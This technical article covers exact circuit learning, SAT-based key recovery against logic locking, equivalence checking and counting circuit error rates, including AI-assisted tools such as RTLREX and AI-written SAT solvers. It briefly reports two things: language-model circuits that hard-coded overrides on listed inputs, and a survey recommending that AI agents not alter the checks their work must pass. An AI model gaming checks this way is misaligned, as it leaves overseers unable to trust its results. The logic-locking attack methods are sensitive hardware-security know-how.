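With membership queries alone, identifying a point function on n bits, which outputs 1 on one special input and 0 on all others, can take 2^n − 1 queries. Angluin proved that adding equivalence queries does not help if every proposal must itself be a point function. An adversary can reject each proposal and return that proposal's special input as the counterexample, which eliminates only one candidate. But if the learner may propose the constant 0, the only possible counterexample is the true special input, so one equivalence query identifies the function.

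The same difficulty makes the solver loop work poorly when the class is defined only by a limit on circuit size. Suppose the target has 64 input bits and a circuit of 900 gates, and the class contains all circuits of up to 1,000 two-input gates. For any input the learner has not tried, 63 AND gates can detect that input and one XOR gate can flip the output there, giving a 964-gate circuit that still fits every example. The solver will keep finding disagreements until the learner has tried all 2^64 inputs. The loop needs a class that leaves less room for changing the output on a single input, such as a template with few settings or circuits built from a small library of parts.

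With equivalence queries, a learner needs at most about 24,100 counterexamples for the same class of 1,000-gate circuits. This bound comes from the halving argument. The learner proposes a function that gives, on each input, the majority output of all candidates that fit the data so far. A counterexample is an input on which this majority is wrong, so it eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates. Starting from |H| candidates, at most log₂|H| counterexamples leave a single function.

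A majority vote over 2^24,100 circuits is too large to write down. Bshouty, Cleve and colleagues (1996) avoided this problem in *Oracles and Queries That Are Sufficient for Exact Learning*, proving that a randomized learner can identify circuits exactly in expected polynomial time if it has equivalence queries and an NP oracle, an imaginary device that answers any question in NP in one step. As Tamon (2014) explains in *Learning with the Aid of an Oracle*, the NP oracle lets the learner draw candidates that fit the examples uniformly at random, and the majority vote of a modest sample can be used in place of the majority vote of all of them.

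A small sample of candidates is enough. An input is lopsided if more than three quarters of the candidates agree on its output. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority vote of m sampled candidates differs from that large majority on a given lopsided input with probability at most e^(−m/8). For 64 input bits, about 400 sampled candidates keep the chance of this happening on any of the 2^64 inputs below 1%. If it doesn't happen, any counterexample to the sample's vote eliminates at least a quarter of all candidates. On a lopsided input, the vote matched the large majority, so more than three quarters are eliminated. On any other input, at least a quarter of the candidates give each output, so at least a quarter are eliminated whichever output is wrong.

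However, the proposed circuits are larger than the target. For a target with s gates, each proposal has on the order of sn + n log n gates, because it contains on the order of n sampled circuits and a part that counts their votes.

The theorem does not conflict with the cryptographic results on learning, because an NP oracle would also break the cryptography. SAT solvers can handle many NP problems quickly in practice, but none is known to find the key of a good pseudorandom function quickly. Seshia notes that industry routinely checks whether two circuits are equivalent, but that building a circuit from a set of parts is harder in theory and feasible only in very limited settings.

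### Replacing the equivalence query with samples

A black box cannot answer an equivalence query, but someone with a reference design can build a checker to act as an oracle that does. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) describes designing the oracle as part of the solution in formal synthesis, and as a main difference from machine learning.

When there is no reference to compare against, Angluin tests each proposal on random examples instead. A mismatch serves as the counterexample, and a run with no mismatches counts as "yes". The failure probability is split over the rounds, as in the test-and-repair loop. The learner then has a PAC guarantee instead of guaranteed correctness on every input.

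Point functions, which output 1 on exactly one input, show how large that loss can be. On 64 bits, with ε = 10^-3 and δ = 10^-6, about 58,000 random examples are enough for a PAC guarantee over the whole class. Under uniform inputs, the target will almost certainly output 0 on all of them. The learner can then return the point function for any input it has not seen, which is wrong on at most two of the 2^64 inputs. This meets the PAC standard, even though the learner knows almost nothing about where the target outputs 1.

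### Logic locking as a practical test

Logic locking, the secret-key scheme from the first section, suits the solver loop unusually well because the target is certain to be one of the functions that the locked netlist c(θ, x) can compute. In *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015) used the loop to recover keys. According to *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026), this attack showed that the number of possible keys is an inadequate measure of security, and designers should instead report how many queries and how much time an attack needs.

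Thornton measured the effect of each query by counting the surviving keys exactly. Once a query fixes the ordinary inputs, every wire in the netlist depends only on the key bits. A decision diagram can then represent the set of keys that give the recorded outputs, and a program can count them without listing them. In one experiment, Thornton locked an eight-bit adder with 24 key bits in three ways and applied random inputs:

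| Random queries | Keys left, key gates at random places | Keys left, key gates placed to interfere with each other | Keys left, point-function lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 |
| 1 | 98,304 | 131,072 | 16,777,215 |
| 3 | 49,152 | 48 | 16,777,213 |
| 6 | 8,192 | 3 | 16,777,210 |
| 8 | 8,192 | 1 | 16,777,208 |
| 12 | 8,192 | 1 | 16,777,204 |

The first two locks put XOR-type gates on wires inside the circuit, so a wrong key bit inverts a signal and makes many outputs wrong. A single random input then eliminates over 99% of the keys. The 8,192 keys that remain under random placement all make the adder work correctly, so 13 of its 24 key bits add no protection. This does not matter for certification, because the aim is to find the right function and any of these keys gives it.

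Each query to the point-function lock eliminates exactly one key, and Thornton confirmed this rate over 300 queries. In SARLock, a well-known lock of this type, each wrong key corrupts the output on a single input, so a query on that input eliminates only that key. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) lists several later locks that also limit the attack to one wrong key per round. With 64 key bits, the attack could therefore need almost 2^64 queries.

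Slowing the attack this way has a drawback for the designer, because a chip with a wrong key still behaves almost correctly. If each wrong key of a 64-bit lock fails on one input in 2^64, even a guessed key is accurate to nineteen nines on random inputs. An attack that accepts an approximate key can therefore stop almost at once with near-perfect accuracy, although it has learned almost nothing about the key. The recovered circuit may work very well for a pirate, unless the designer made it fail on an input that users need.

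*Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026) points to another weakness of locks that confine errors to a few inputs. These locks leave recognisable structures in the netlist, and some attacks read the key from those structures without querying the chip. Someone learning a circuit from a pure black box has no netlist, so they cannot use these attacks.

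### What seventy benchmark locks retained

Thornton then applied random queries to 70 published benchmarks with advertised keys of 32 to 256 bits. Every benchmark lost between 4.65 and 152.09 bits of its key, where each lost bit halves the number of surviving keys. The largest loss came from a 256-bit lock after 31 queries. Random queries left only the correct key on two locked multipliers, after 11 queries for the one with a 32-bit key and 23 for the one with a 64-bit key.

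Most of these figures understate the loss, since further queries can only remove more keys. The count sometimes levelled off before falling further. One 32-bit lock still had 18.77 bits after 120 random queries and was barely losing any, but 1,233 queries brought it down to 3.00 bits.

A separate family of 24 benchmarks, built by manipulating decision diagrams, included some locks on which random queries eliminated no keys at all. Two explanations would look the same from outside. Either the key has no effect on the output, or it matters only on inputs too rare to turn up. Thornton used a solver to choose the queries and compared the results:

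| 32-bit lock | Chosen queries | Bits left | Bits left after as many random queries | Bits left after 100 random queries | Solver proved that the remaining keys are equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c432-SL320 | 11 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 1.00 | Yes |
| c1355-RN320 | 12 | 5.46 | 10.60 | 1.00 | No |
| c880-RN320 | 11 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | Yes |
| c5315-BS320 | 10 | 24.44 | 32.00 | 32.00 | Yes |
| c880-BS320 | 12 | 19.61 | 32.00 | 32.00 | No |

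On c5315-BS320, where the key did affect the output, ten chosen queries removed 7.56 bits of uncertainty about the key in three seconds of solver time. The solver then proved that no input could separate the remaining keys. A hundred random queries had removed no uncertainty, and their results did not show that any keys could still be eliminated.

Chosen queries are not always more effective than random ones. On c1355-RN320, a hundred random queries, which take the attacker almost no effort, removed more candidate keys than twelve chosen queries did. The solver is also slowest where it is most useful, because when keys rarely produce different outputs, an input that distinguishes them is hard to find. The first query for one such lock took 35 minutes. However, only the solver's proof can show that the search is complete.

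### When the target's answers vary

The loop works only if the recorded answers are correct. In the toy class, if the target is OR but the equipment misreads its output on 11 as 0, the learner eliminates OR and certifies XOR. Repeating the measurement could reveal a single misreading, but some targets are themselves random, for instance because noise occasionally flips a wire inside the circuit.

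Ahmed and Shamsi model a circuit with random outputs by giving it extra inputs that nobody can see or control and that take random values with known probabilities. The ordinary query loop treats a single random answer as a permanent fact, so it may discard the right key. In their tests, it stopped after an average of 1.63 queries and got 56.2% of the key bits right, little better than guessing.

One method replaces the SAT solver with a stochastic one, which looks for settings that make a formula true with the highest probability. The solver picks an input and two keys whose outputs on that input are most likely to differ. The learner then repeats the query and records the majority answer. Exact recovery can still be proved if the randomness cannot affect the outputs for enough inputs. On circuits with four to eight inputs, the method often found provably correct keys, but many of the larger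 cases exceeded the 30-minute limit.

For bigger circuits, the researchers gathered the queries with a method that needed less computation and called the solver once at the end. On a circuit of 546 gates with 16 key bits and 16 random inputs, each equal to 1 with a probability of 5%, this found a key exactly equivalent to the right one from 17 queries in eight and a half minutes. Simulated annealing with the same number of queries ended with an error rate of about 1%. With 32 key bits and 32 random inputs, the solver method ran out of time with an error rate of 4%, against 1% for annealing. The researchers could confirm exact equivalence because they knew the right key. An attacker who used the faster method would have a good candidate but could not prove that it was equivalent.

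### Certifying a single output

A user may not need to identify the whole function. *Learning algorithms from circuit lower bounds* (Pich, 2020) describes a way to predict the output on one unseen input y. For a given size s, the user tries to prove that no circuit of s gates fits all the recorded examples and outputs 0 on y. If the proof succeeds and the target has a circuit of s gates, the target must output 1 on y. A similar proof with the outputs swapped would certify a 0.

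In the majority example from the first section, the learner has seen the first six rows, from 000 to 101. Only two-input AND and OR gates count toward the limit, and inversions are free. With a limit of two gates, c AND (a OR b) is the only function that fits, so the learner can certify an output of 0 on 110 and 1 on 111. With a limit of four gates, majority and c AND (a XOR b) also fit. Majority outputs 1 on 110, and c AND (a XOR b) outputs 0 on 111, so the learner can no longer certify either output. Majority needs more than two gates, so a learner who wrongly assumed the two-gate limit would have certified the wrong output on 110.

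Pich calls the prediction zero-error. The method covers only one input at a time, but it either supplies a proof or makes no prediction, whereas a PAC learner does not identify the inputs its circuit gets wrong.

The main drawback, as Pich acknowledges, is that the learner must know s. Pich defines the right prediction as the output of the smallest circuit that fits the data, and a learner could find that circuit's size by proving that no smaller one fits. But the target may not be the smallest fitting circuit, as in the case of majority. Pich also suggests guessing the size at random and measuring how often the resulting predictions are right. This is more practical, but the predictions are no longer error-free.

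The learner also can't set a generous size limit to be safe. On 64 input bits, 64 extra gates are enough to flip any fitting circuit's output on a single unseen input y, leaving its other outputs unchanged. If the limit is at least 64 gates above the size of the smallest fitting circuit, no unseen input's output can be certified. The learner would therefore have to know the target's size to within 63 gates.

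Finding a proof can also be infeasible even when the examples determine the answer. For a pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key, a few hundred examples should leave only one possible key, and that key fixes every other output. But an efficient method for proving each of those outputs would also predict them, which a pseudorandom function is designed to prevent.

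## Proving equivalence against a reference design

The solver's final proof in the previous section compared candidate circuits only with each other. If a readable reference design is available, the solver can instead compare the learned circuit with a description of the target.

### Turning two circuits into one formula

Suppose the reference is a circuit for three-bit majority, (a AND b) OR (c AND (a OR b)), and the learned circuit is the faulty c AND (a OR b) from the first section. A miter feeds a, b and c to both circuits and joins their outputs with an XOR gate, whose output m is 1 exactly when the circuits disagree. The solver must either find an input that makes m equal to 1 or prove that none exists.

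SAT solvers usually take a formula as a list of clauses. A clause is an OR of variables, some of them negated, and a solution must make every clause true. The standard translation gives each gate's output its own variable and describes the gate with a few clauses. For an AND gate with inputs x and y and output g, they are

(NOT g OR x), (NOT g OR y), (g OR NOT x OR NOT y).

The first two clauses force g to be 0 when either input is 0, and the third forces it to be 1 when both inputs are 1. An OR gate also takes three clauses, and an XOR gate takes four. This miter has three inputs and seven gates, so its formula has ten variables and 22 clauses, plus one that requires m to be 1.

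If the formula is satisfiable, the circuits differ, and each solution contains an input on which they disagree. Here the only solution has a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, so the learned circuit is wrong on input 110. The inputs determine the value of every gate, so a miter's formula has exactly one solution for each input on which the circuits disagree.

If the formula is unsatisfiable, no input makes m equal to 1, so the circuits are equivalent. This happens when the learned circuit is (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b)). The terms a OR b and a XOR b differ only when a and b are both 1, and then a AND b already makes the output 1.

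### Proofs that a small program can check

Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running both circuits on it. An answer of "unsatisfiable" is harder to trust, because a bug in the solver could produce it. Solvers can write out a proof, a list of new clauses that each follow from earlier ones. To check a new clause, a separate program assumes the clause is false and fills in every value that the earlier clauses then force. If this produces a contradiction, the clause follows from the earlier ones. The proof is complete when the program reaches a contradiction without assuming anything.

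For the two equivalent majority circuits, six steps are enough. In each one, the two outputs turn out equal, which contradicts the clause that says m is 1:

| Step | New clause | Assumption | Values that follow | Both outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NOT a OR NOT b | a = 1, b = 1 | None needed | 1 |
| 2 | NOT a OR NOT c | a = 1, c = 1 | b = 0, from step 1 | 1 |
| 3 | NOT a | a = 1 | b = 0 and c = 0, from steps 1 and 2 | 0 |
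| 4 | NOT b OR NOT c | b = 1, c = 1 | a = 0, from step 3 | 1 |
| 5 | NOT b | b = 1 | a = 0 and c = 0, from steps 3 and 4 | 0 |
| 6 | Contradiction | None | a = 0 and b = 0, from steps 3 and 5 | 0 |

With only three inputs, this is little more than a list of cases, but in a larger formula a single new clause can rule out a huge number of inputs.

*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) uses proof checking to make AI-written solvers safe to use. One program fills in details that the solver left out of its proof, and then a small, formally verified program checks the result. An error in the solver can make the checker reject a proof, but it can't lead to a false certificate. One solver lost a minus sign whenever the sign fell at the edge of a 64-kilobyte block of input, so it worked on the wrong formula, and the checker rejected its answer. Six other rejections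 were false alarms, caused by a bug in the program that fills in the details.

The certificate covers only the formula. If the software that built the miter left out an output bit or swapped two input wires, the checker will still accept a valid proof about the wrong pair of circuits.

### Comparing decision diagrams

Another way to compare two circuits is to build a complete binary decision diagram for each, without the guesses that filled the unexplored parts of the learned processor's diagram. If every path in both diagrams reads the input bits in the same order, and a program merges identical nodes and removes any node whose two branches lead to the same place, each function has exactly one possible diagram, called its canonical form. Two circuits are then equivalent exactly when their diagrams are identical.

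If the order is a, b, c, both correct majority circuits produce the same diagram, with one node for a, two for b and one for c. The faulty circuit's diagram has only three nodes.

Decision diagrams work well on the 64-bit equality comparator, whose faults random tests almost never find. If the variable order alternates between the two words, the diagram needs three nodes per bit position. One node reads the first word's bit, and the other two read the second word's matching bit, one for each value of the first. The diagram has 192 nodes and covers all 2^128 pairs of words.

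The diagram's size depends heavily on the order in which it reads the bits. If it reads all of the first word before the second, it needs a separate node for each of the 2^64 possible first words. For some functions, such as the middle bits of a product, the diagram grows exponentially with the length of the numbers in any order.

### SAT sweeping

Two versions of the same design often share much of their internal structure. SAT sweeping uses this to break one large proof into many small ones:

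1. Run both circuits on random inputs and group the internal signals that had the same value every time.
2. Start near the inputs. For two signals in the same group, ask the solver whether any input makes them differ.
3. If none does, merge the two signals, which simplifies the rest of the miter. Otherwise, add the solver's counterexample to the simulated inputs, which separates the two signals and perhaps others.
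4. Repeat until the outputs are settled.

Suppose the simulation of the two correct majority circuits uses only the inputs 000, 011, 101 and 110. The signals c AND (a OR b) and c AND (a XOR b) match on all four, so they look equal. The solver shows that they differ on 111, where the first is 1 and the second is 0. It confirms that the two copies of a AND b are equal, and then that the two circuits' outputs are equal.

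Random inputs are only a source of guesses here. A wrong guess costs some solving time but cannot produce a false proof.

Sweeping works best when one circuit is an optimized version of the other. A circuit learned from examples, like the learned processor, may share few internal signals with an engineer's design, so proving the two equivalent could be much harder.

### Why multipliers resist

Two multipliers can add the same partial products in different orders. Their intermediate sums then differ, so sweeping finds few equal signals between the partial products and the final result. Decision diagrams become too large, and a general SAT solver must work through a very large number of carry combinations.

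Algebraic methods treat each bit as the number 0 or 1. The AND of x and y is then xy, and their XOR is x + y − 2xy. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RTLREX*, illustrate this with a half adder, which adds two bits and outputs a sum bit s = x + y − 2xy and a carry bit c = xy. The carry counts double, so the output has the value

s + 2c = x + y − 2xy + 2xy = x + y.

The product terms cancel, and a program can replace the two gates with one addition.

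The same step proves that a small multiplier is correct. Suppose a circuit multiplies a two-bit number with bits a1 and a0 by another with bits b1 and b0. Four AND gates compute the partial products, and a0b0 is the lowest output bit, y0. A half adder adds a1b0 and a0b1 to give y1 and a carry k, and a second half adder adds k and a1b1 to give y2 and y3. Working back from the outputs, we get

y0 + 2y1 + 4y2 + 8y3
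= a0b0 + 2y1 + 4(k + a1b1)
= a0b0 + 2(a1b0 + a0b1) + 4a1b1
= (a0 + 2a1)(b0 + 2b1).

The last line is the product of the two input numbers, so the circuit is right on all 16 inputs. The same cancellation keeps the expressions manageable in much larger multipliers if the program can find the adders. Optimization software often makes the boundaries between adders hard to identify. The terms then cancel too late, and the expression can become enormous. Tang and colleagues normally set a limit of 100,000 terms, but raised it to a million for one circuit of 7,416 gates.

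### Guessing from examples and proving from the netlist

Tang and colleagues' system, RTLREX, takes a netlist whose original design is missing and searches for a short, readable description of the same function. It first treats the netlist almost like a black box. Its tools run the netlist on random and chosen inputs and fit arithmetic expressions to the results, while a language model selects what to try next. It then tries to prove that the description and the netlist agree on every input.

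For one circuit, the first description failed the check, and the language model requested tests near a boundary. When two inputs summed to 511, their sum added 511 to the output, but when they summed to 512, it added −512. The circuit was storing the sum as a signed ten-bit number. With the description corrected to reflect this, the proof succeeded.

Tang and colleagues' system, RTLREX, recovered and proved descriptions for all 30 netlists from a 2022 contest, compared with 23 and 26 for two earlier methods. Standard equivalence checking proved 15 of them, algebra proved six, and the other nine needed both. The largest netlist had 91,584 gates and 830 input bits, and RTLREX recovered its function as a sum of 13 products. To prove this description correct, RTLREX built an intermediate circuit that kept most of the netlist but did the final addition with clearly separated adders. Standard checking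 could prove this circuit equivalent to the netlist, and algebra could prove it equivalent to the sum of products.

Tang and colleagues also found a flaw in WolFEx, one of the earlier methods, which counted two circuits as equivalent if the checker found no counterexample before the time limit. A timeout proves nothing about the remaining inputs. It is even weaker evidence than passing random tests, because it doesn't support a bound on the error rate. RTLREX reports such cases as unknown.

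A second experiment started from complete truth tables with 8 to 16 input bits. A program can compare every row of tables this small, so no proof engine is necessary. RTLREX produced correct circuits for all 100 tables, which had about 4.5 million rows in total. The same language model without the specialized tools produced correct circuits for 81. Three of those 81 circuits computed an arithmetic function and then overrode its result on a few listed inputs. These overrides are safe when the table is complete, but with only some of the rows they would resemble the input-by-input repairs that made reused tests misleading.

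### Solvers written by AI

Green and colleagues had an AI coding agent write a new SAT solver for each of 189 families of formulas. The agent saw 80% of the formulas in a family, and the researchers tested the solver on the rest. On average, each solver took about an hour and a half to produce and cost $37. The researchers compared the best specialized solver for each family with the most suitable of four competition-winning general solvers. Their score combined running time with a penalty for unsolved formulas. The specialized solvers' scores were better by a factor of 12 on average, or five when the time for proof checking was included, but they did better on only 121 of the 189 families.

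A general solver built from more than a hundred prototype specialists won the SAT track at the 2026 SAT Competition. A different solver won overall.

The researchers also tested specialists on circuit equivalence, using designs from OpenTitan, an open-source hardware security project, and OpenROAD-flow-scripts, a collection of chip-design scripts and examples. They compared each specialist with the equivalence checker in ABC, an open-source tool that combines SAT solving with reasoning about circuit structure. Figures above 1 mean that the specialist was faster:

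| Circuit pairs | Number compared | Speed-up without proof checking | Speed-up with proof checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan, original set | 292 | 1.64 | 1.15 |
| OpenTitan, new circuits | 8 of 16 | 3.47 | 2.17 |
| OpenROAD, original set | 72 | 2.16 | 0.61 |
| OpenROAD, new circuits | 32 | 2.81 | 1.21 |

The agent developed the specialists using formulas from the original sets, so the new circuits are the fairer test. But the OpenTitan specialist could not handle half of its new pairs, while ABC finished all 16. These gains are also much smaller than the average across the 189 families, probably because ABC already exploits the structure of circuits.

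The last column compares unequal results because ABC ran without independent proof checking. Checking made the specialist slower than ABC on the original OpenROAD pairs, but its answers came with certificates, which someone certifying a circuit may well consider worth the extra time.

Zheng, Imperial and colleagues call the use of language models in equivalence checking "relatively immature" in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026). One model that predicted whether two designs were equivalent was right 68.1% of the time, so its predictions could help sort cases but not certify them. In most systems, the language model proposes or repairs a design, and a conventional engine either proves equivalence or returns a counterexample.

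### Circuits with a clock

So far, each proof has covered a single step of computation. The simplest way to compare two clocked circuits is to pair each register in one with a register in the other. The checker can then build an ordinary miter by treating stored bits as inputs and outputs, as in the first section. If the miter is unsatisfiable and both circuits start with the same stored values, then by induction they agree at every time step.

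Green and colleagues paired registers in their OpenROAD tests, but they describe the results as comparisons of the logic between registers, not as proofs over any number of clock cycles. Extending the results to all clock cycles would also require showing that the paired registers start with the same values.

Pairing registers can produce false alarms. Suppose three registers, r1, r2 and r3, hold a single 1 that moves round in a circle, so the stored bits are always 100, 010 or 001. One version of the circuit outputs r1 OR r2, and the other outputs NOT r3. They agree in all three states, but the solver will report a difference in a state the circuit never enters, such as 000.

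An invariant can rule out such states. Here the invariant is that exactly one register holds a 1. The solver proves that this is true at the start, that every step preserves it, and that the outputs agree whenever it is true. Together, these three results prove that the outputs agree at every time step.

Sometimes the two designs have no registers that can be paired, for instance when one counter stores its value in binary and the other uses a separate register for each possible count. The invariant then has to describe how the two sets of stored bits correspond, and finding it can be the hardest part of the proof. Zheng and colleagues describe CIII, in which a language model proposes invariants and a formal tool tests them. If the tool rejects a proposal, the model receives the step where the induction failed and tries again. The method has verified several RISC-V processor designs.

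Another option is to check only the first k time steps, using one copy of the circuit for each step. This avoids the need for an invariant but does not cover later steps. Finding a fault that appears when a 32-bit counter overflows would require more than four billion copies. Proving equivalence over all time steps is PSPACE-complete in general, which most researchers believe makes it harder than the single-step problem.

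### How hard the problem is in general

The single-step equivalence problem is coNP-complete. It is in coNP because an input on which two circuits disagree is easy to check. It is at least as hard as proving that a formula has no solution, because a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its circuit is equivalent to the constant 0. A method that was fast for every pair of circuits would therefore imply that P equals NP. Unless NP equals coNP, there is also no proof format that has short proofs for every equivalent pair.

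These limits apply to the worst case. As Green and colleagues note, formulas from real problems are usually much easier than average, and modern solvers can handle some with millions of variables and clauses.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) presented an algorithm that refutes the exponential time hypothesis, as did OpenAI's work from the same month. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input, and Anthropic has a formal version of the result in the proof language Lean. The algorithm solves 3-SAT, whose clauses have at most three variables, in time 2^o(n), where the exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables n. If a miter's gates have at most two inputs, the clauses in its formula also have at most three variables, so the algorithm applies directly.

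However, n includes a variable for every gate. For two 64-bit multipliers with about 24,000 gates each, the miter has only 128 input bits but roughly 48,000 variables. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) gives a bound of 2^O(n/√log n) for formulas whose number of clauses is proportional to n. If we ignore the hidden constant and use base-2 logarithms, that is about 2^12,000 steps, whereas trying every input takes 2^128 runs of the circuits.

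The improvement is therefore measured in the number of gates rather than inputs, so the new bound can beat exhaustive testing only if the circuits have very few gates per input bit. The blog post on Computational Complexity describes a similar obstacle for the travelling salesman problem, where translating the problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the algorithm gives nothing new. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), even a translation with about n log n variables is too large to keep the advantage.

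Strassle also covers problems in which each constraint is a circuit that reads up to n^0.9 of the variables. A miter that splits into such blocks would need variables only for its inputs and the wires between blocks, not for every gate. In theory, this could help with circuits made of large, loosely connected parts.

None of this makes practical equivalence checking faster. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that, counting only the main terms, algorithms of this type give no gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

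A weaker hardness assumption is still plausible. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that the Satisfiability Hypothesis, proposed in 1990, is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above 0. A formula with s variables and clauses becomes a circuit whose gate count is proportional to s. So if the hypothesis is true, no method can check equivalence for every pair of circuits with s gates in time 2^(s^0.99).

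### What a solver needs to read

When the target is a black box, the formula has clauses for the learned circuit but none for the target. Examples fix the target's output only on the inputs already tried, so the solver will always find a possible disagreement on an untried input unless there is a justified restriction on the target.

An equivalence proof needs a readable reference, a correct pairing of the two circuits' inputs, outputs and registers, and a statement of any inputs that cannot occur. For a learned processor, the reference could be a formal model of its instruction set. This model specifies how each instruction changes the registers, the memory and the address of the next instruction. RISC-V has such a model, written in the language Sail.

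Enlightenment-1 executes one instruction at a time, so a miter could give the processor and the model the same stored state and instruction and compare the results. The processor's decision diagram is easy to translate into clauses. Each node selects one of two values and takes four clauses, so a million nodes become about four million clauses. The checker could also handle each type of instruction separately, as long as the cases together cover every possible bit pattern.

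Proving equivalence could catch faults that random testing almost never finds. If the processor failed to jump when two different registers held the same number, the solver would search for values that expose the difference from the reference design, however rarely they occur in random inputs.

### When the reference is wrong

A circuit proved equivalent to a reference design has any mistakes the reference has. If Intel had tried to prove that the Pentium's divider matched its lookup table, the proof would have succeeded, because the five wrong entries were in the table itself.

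In their survey, Zheng and colleagues warn that tests and models generated from a specification may share the design's misinterpretations of it. A proof's assumptions about possible inputs can also be wrong. If it assumes that two registers never hold the same number, it will miss the faulty jump. If its assumptions contradict each other, any claim will pass. Zheng and colleagues also recommend that AI agents distinguish faults in a design from faults in its specification, instead of changing the checks their own work must pass.

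However, a faulty model is much less dangerous if its mistakes are independent of the learned circuit's. Suppose the circuit was learned from examples recorded on a real chip, and people wrote the model from the manual. If only one of them is wrong on some input, they disagree there, and the solver can find that input. Running the chip on it shows which one to correct. Once the solver proves that no disagreements remain, any remaining errors are shared by the circuit and the model.

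Shared errors are more likely if the training examples came from a software simulator whose programmers worked from the same manual. Testing the model against a real chip could reveal such errors, but the tests can cover only a sample of inputs. Even with a proof that the circuit matches the model on every input, the evidence that the model matches the chip would still be statistical.

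## Measuring error rates too small to sample

An equivalence check shows whether a learned circuit ever disagrees with the reference design, but not how often. A circuit with one known counterexample could fail on half of all inputs or on one in 10^20. Random testing measures common failures well, but N tests give little information about error rates far below 1/N. Two other kinds of methods address these smaller rates. Some count the inputs on which the circuit is wrong, which requires a reference design. Others steer tests towards failures, which also works on a black box if the tester can choose its inputs.

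### Counting the wrong inputs

Each solution of a miter's formula corresponds to one input on which the two circuits disagree, so the error rate under uniform inputs is the number of solutions divided by 2^n. The faulty majority circuit has an error rate of one in eight.

A model counter is a program that counts a formula's solutions without listing them all. It picks a variable, counts the solutions with that variable set to 0 and then to 1, and adds the two counts. Whenever the rest of the formula splits into parts with no variables in common, it counts each part separately and multiplies the counts. For example, a 64-bit equality comparator that always answers "different" is wrong when all 64 pairs of bits match. The pairs share no variables, and each matches in two of its four settings, so there are 2^64 wrong inputs. Dividing by the 2^128 possible inputs gives the same error rate as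 before, 2^-64, or about 5.4 × 10^-20.

Counting is at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists, and usually much harder. Most recent progress on circuits comes from approximate computing, where designers accept some wrong outputs to save area, time or power. Meng, Wang and colleagues, in *VACSEM*, combined a model counter with direct simulation. A 64-bit machine word can hold a signal's values on 64 different inputs, so one instruction can evaluate a gate on all 64. Their program switches to simulation for parts of the formula with many gates per input. These are typical times for ten approximate versions of each circuit:

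| Circuit | Input bits | Gates in the exact version | Time to count wrong inputs | Time to try every input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit adder | 64 | 337 | 0.004 seconds | Over 4 hours |
| 128-bit adder | 256 | 1,403 | 0.4 seconds | Over 4 hours |
| 12-bit multiplier | 24 | 1,213 | 0.26 seconds | 0.34 seconds |
| 16-bit multiplier | 32 | 2,429 | 116 seconds | 176 seconds |

Counting is easy for adders because neighbouring positions interact only through the carry. For the 16-bit multiplier, counting is only 1.5 times as fast as trying all 4.3 billion inputs. The error rates in this experiment ranged from 3 × 10^-6 to 0.2, so random tests could also have estimated them. But counting time depends mainly on the circuit's structure, and a very low error rate does not by itself make counting slower.

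In *MCAC*, Ramprasath, Siddharthan and colleagues (2024) compute several error measures from one formula, including the largest numerical error. Their program arranges the formula as a tree of small tables and passes counts from the leaves to the root. For three designs of approximate 128-bit adder, computing all the measures together took 1 to 11 seconds. The program solved only 15 of 24 approximate 16-bit multipliers, typically in about half an hour. The computation required can grow exponentially with treewidth, which is roughly the number of signals the program must track at once. The estimated treewidth was at most 15 for the adders and about 70 for one of the 16-bit multipliers.

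In *PolyEMAC*, Nadeem, Jha and Drechsler (2026) cut a circuit into slices, one for each output bit, and pass a table of probabilities from each slice to the next. They prove that this takes polynomial time if the number of signals between slices stays constant as the circuit grows. In their approximate adders, a slice had at most six input signals, whether the adder had 8 or 16 bits.

Rounding can make an exact method inaccurate when errors are very rare. Ramprasath and colleagues' program calculates the error rate by subtracting the share of correct inputs from 1, and it stores counts with about 16 significant digits. The comparator's error rate of 5.4 × 10^-20 would therefore round to zero. To measure such a low rate, the program would have to count the wrong inputs directly.

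These counts also assume uniform inputs, and Meng and colleagues leave other distributions to future work. One solution is to place a small circuit in front of the miter that turns fair coin flips into inputs with the desired distribution, and then count over the coin flips. For the comparator, one extra bit could decide whether the second word is random or a copy of the first. The always-"different" circuit is then wrong on 2^128 + 2^64 of the 2^129 possible coin-flip outcomes, an error rate just above one half.

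For the learned processor Enlightenment-1, a miter with a formal model of the instruction set could in principle replace the claim of thirteen nines with an exact figure, but the processor has over 1,700 times as many gates as the 16-bit multiplier in the table. Counting errors separately for each type of instruction and adding the results would split the problem into smaller parts, but each might still be too large to count.

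### Approximate counting with random parities

We often need to know an error rate only to within a factor of two. Approximate counters achieve this accuracy by adding random parity constraints to the miter's formula. For each constraint, the counter picks about half of the input bits at random and requires their XOR to equal a randomly chosen bit. Each wrong input satisfies the constraint with probability one half, so each constraint halves the number of solutions on average. If c solutions remain after m constraints, the original number was probably about c·2^m.

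The always-"different" comparator has 2^64 wrong inputs. Adding 58 constraints should leave about 64 of them, few enough for a SAT solver to list. If it lists 61, the estimate is 61 × 2^58 wrong inputs. Dividing by 2^128 gives an error rate of 5.2 × 10^-20, close to the true value of 5.4 × 10^-20.

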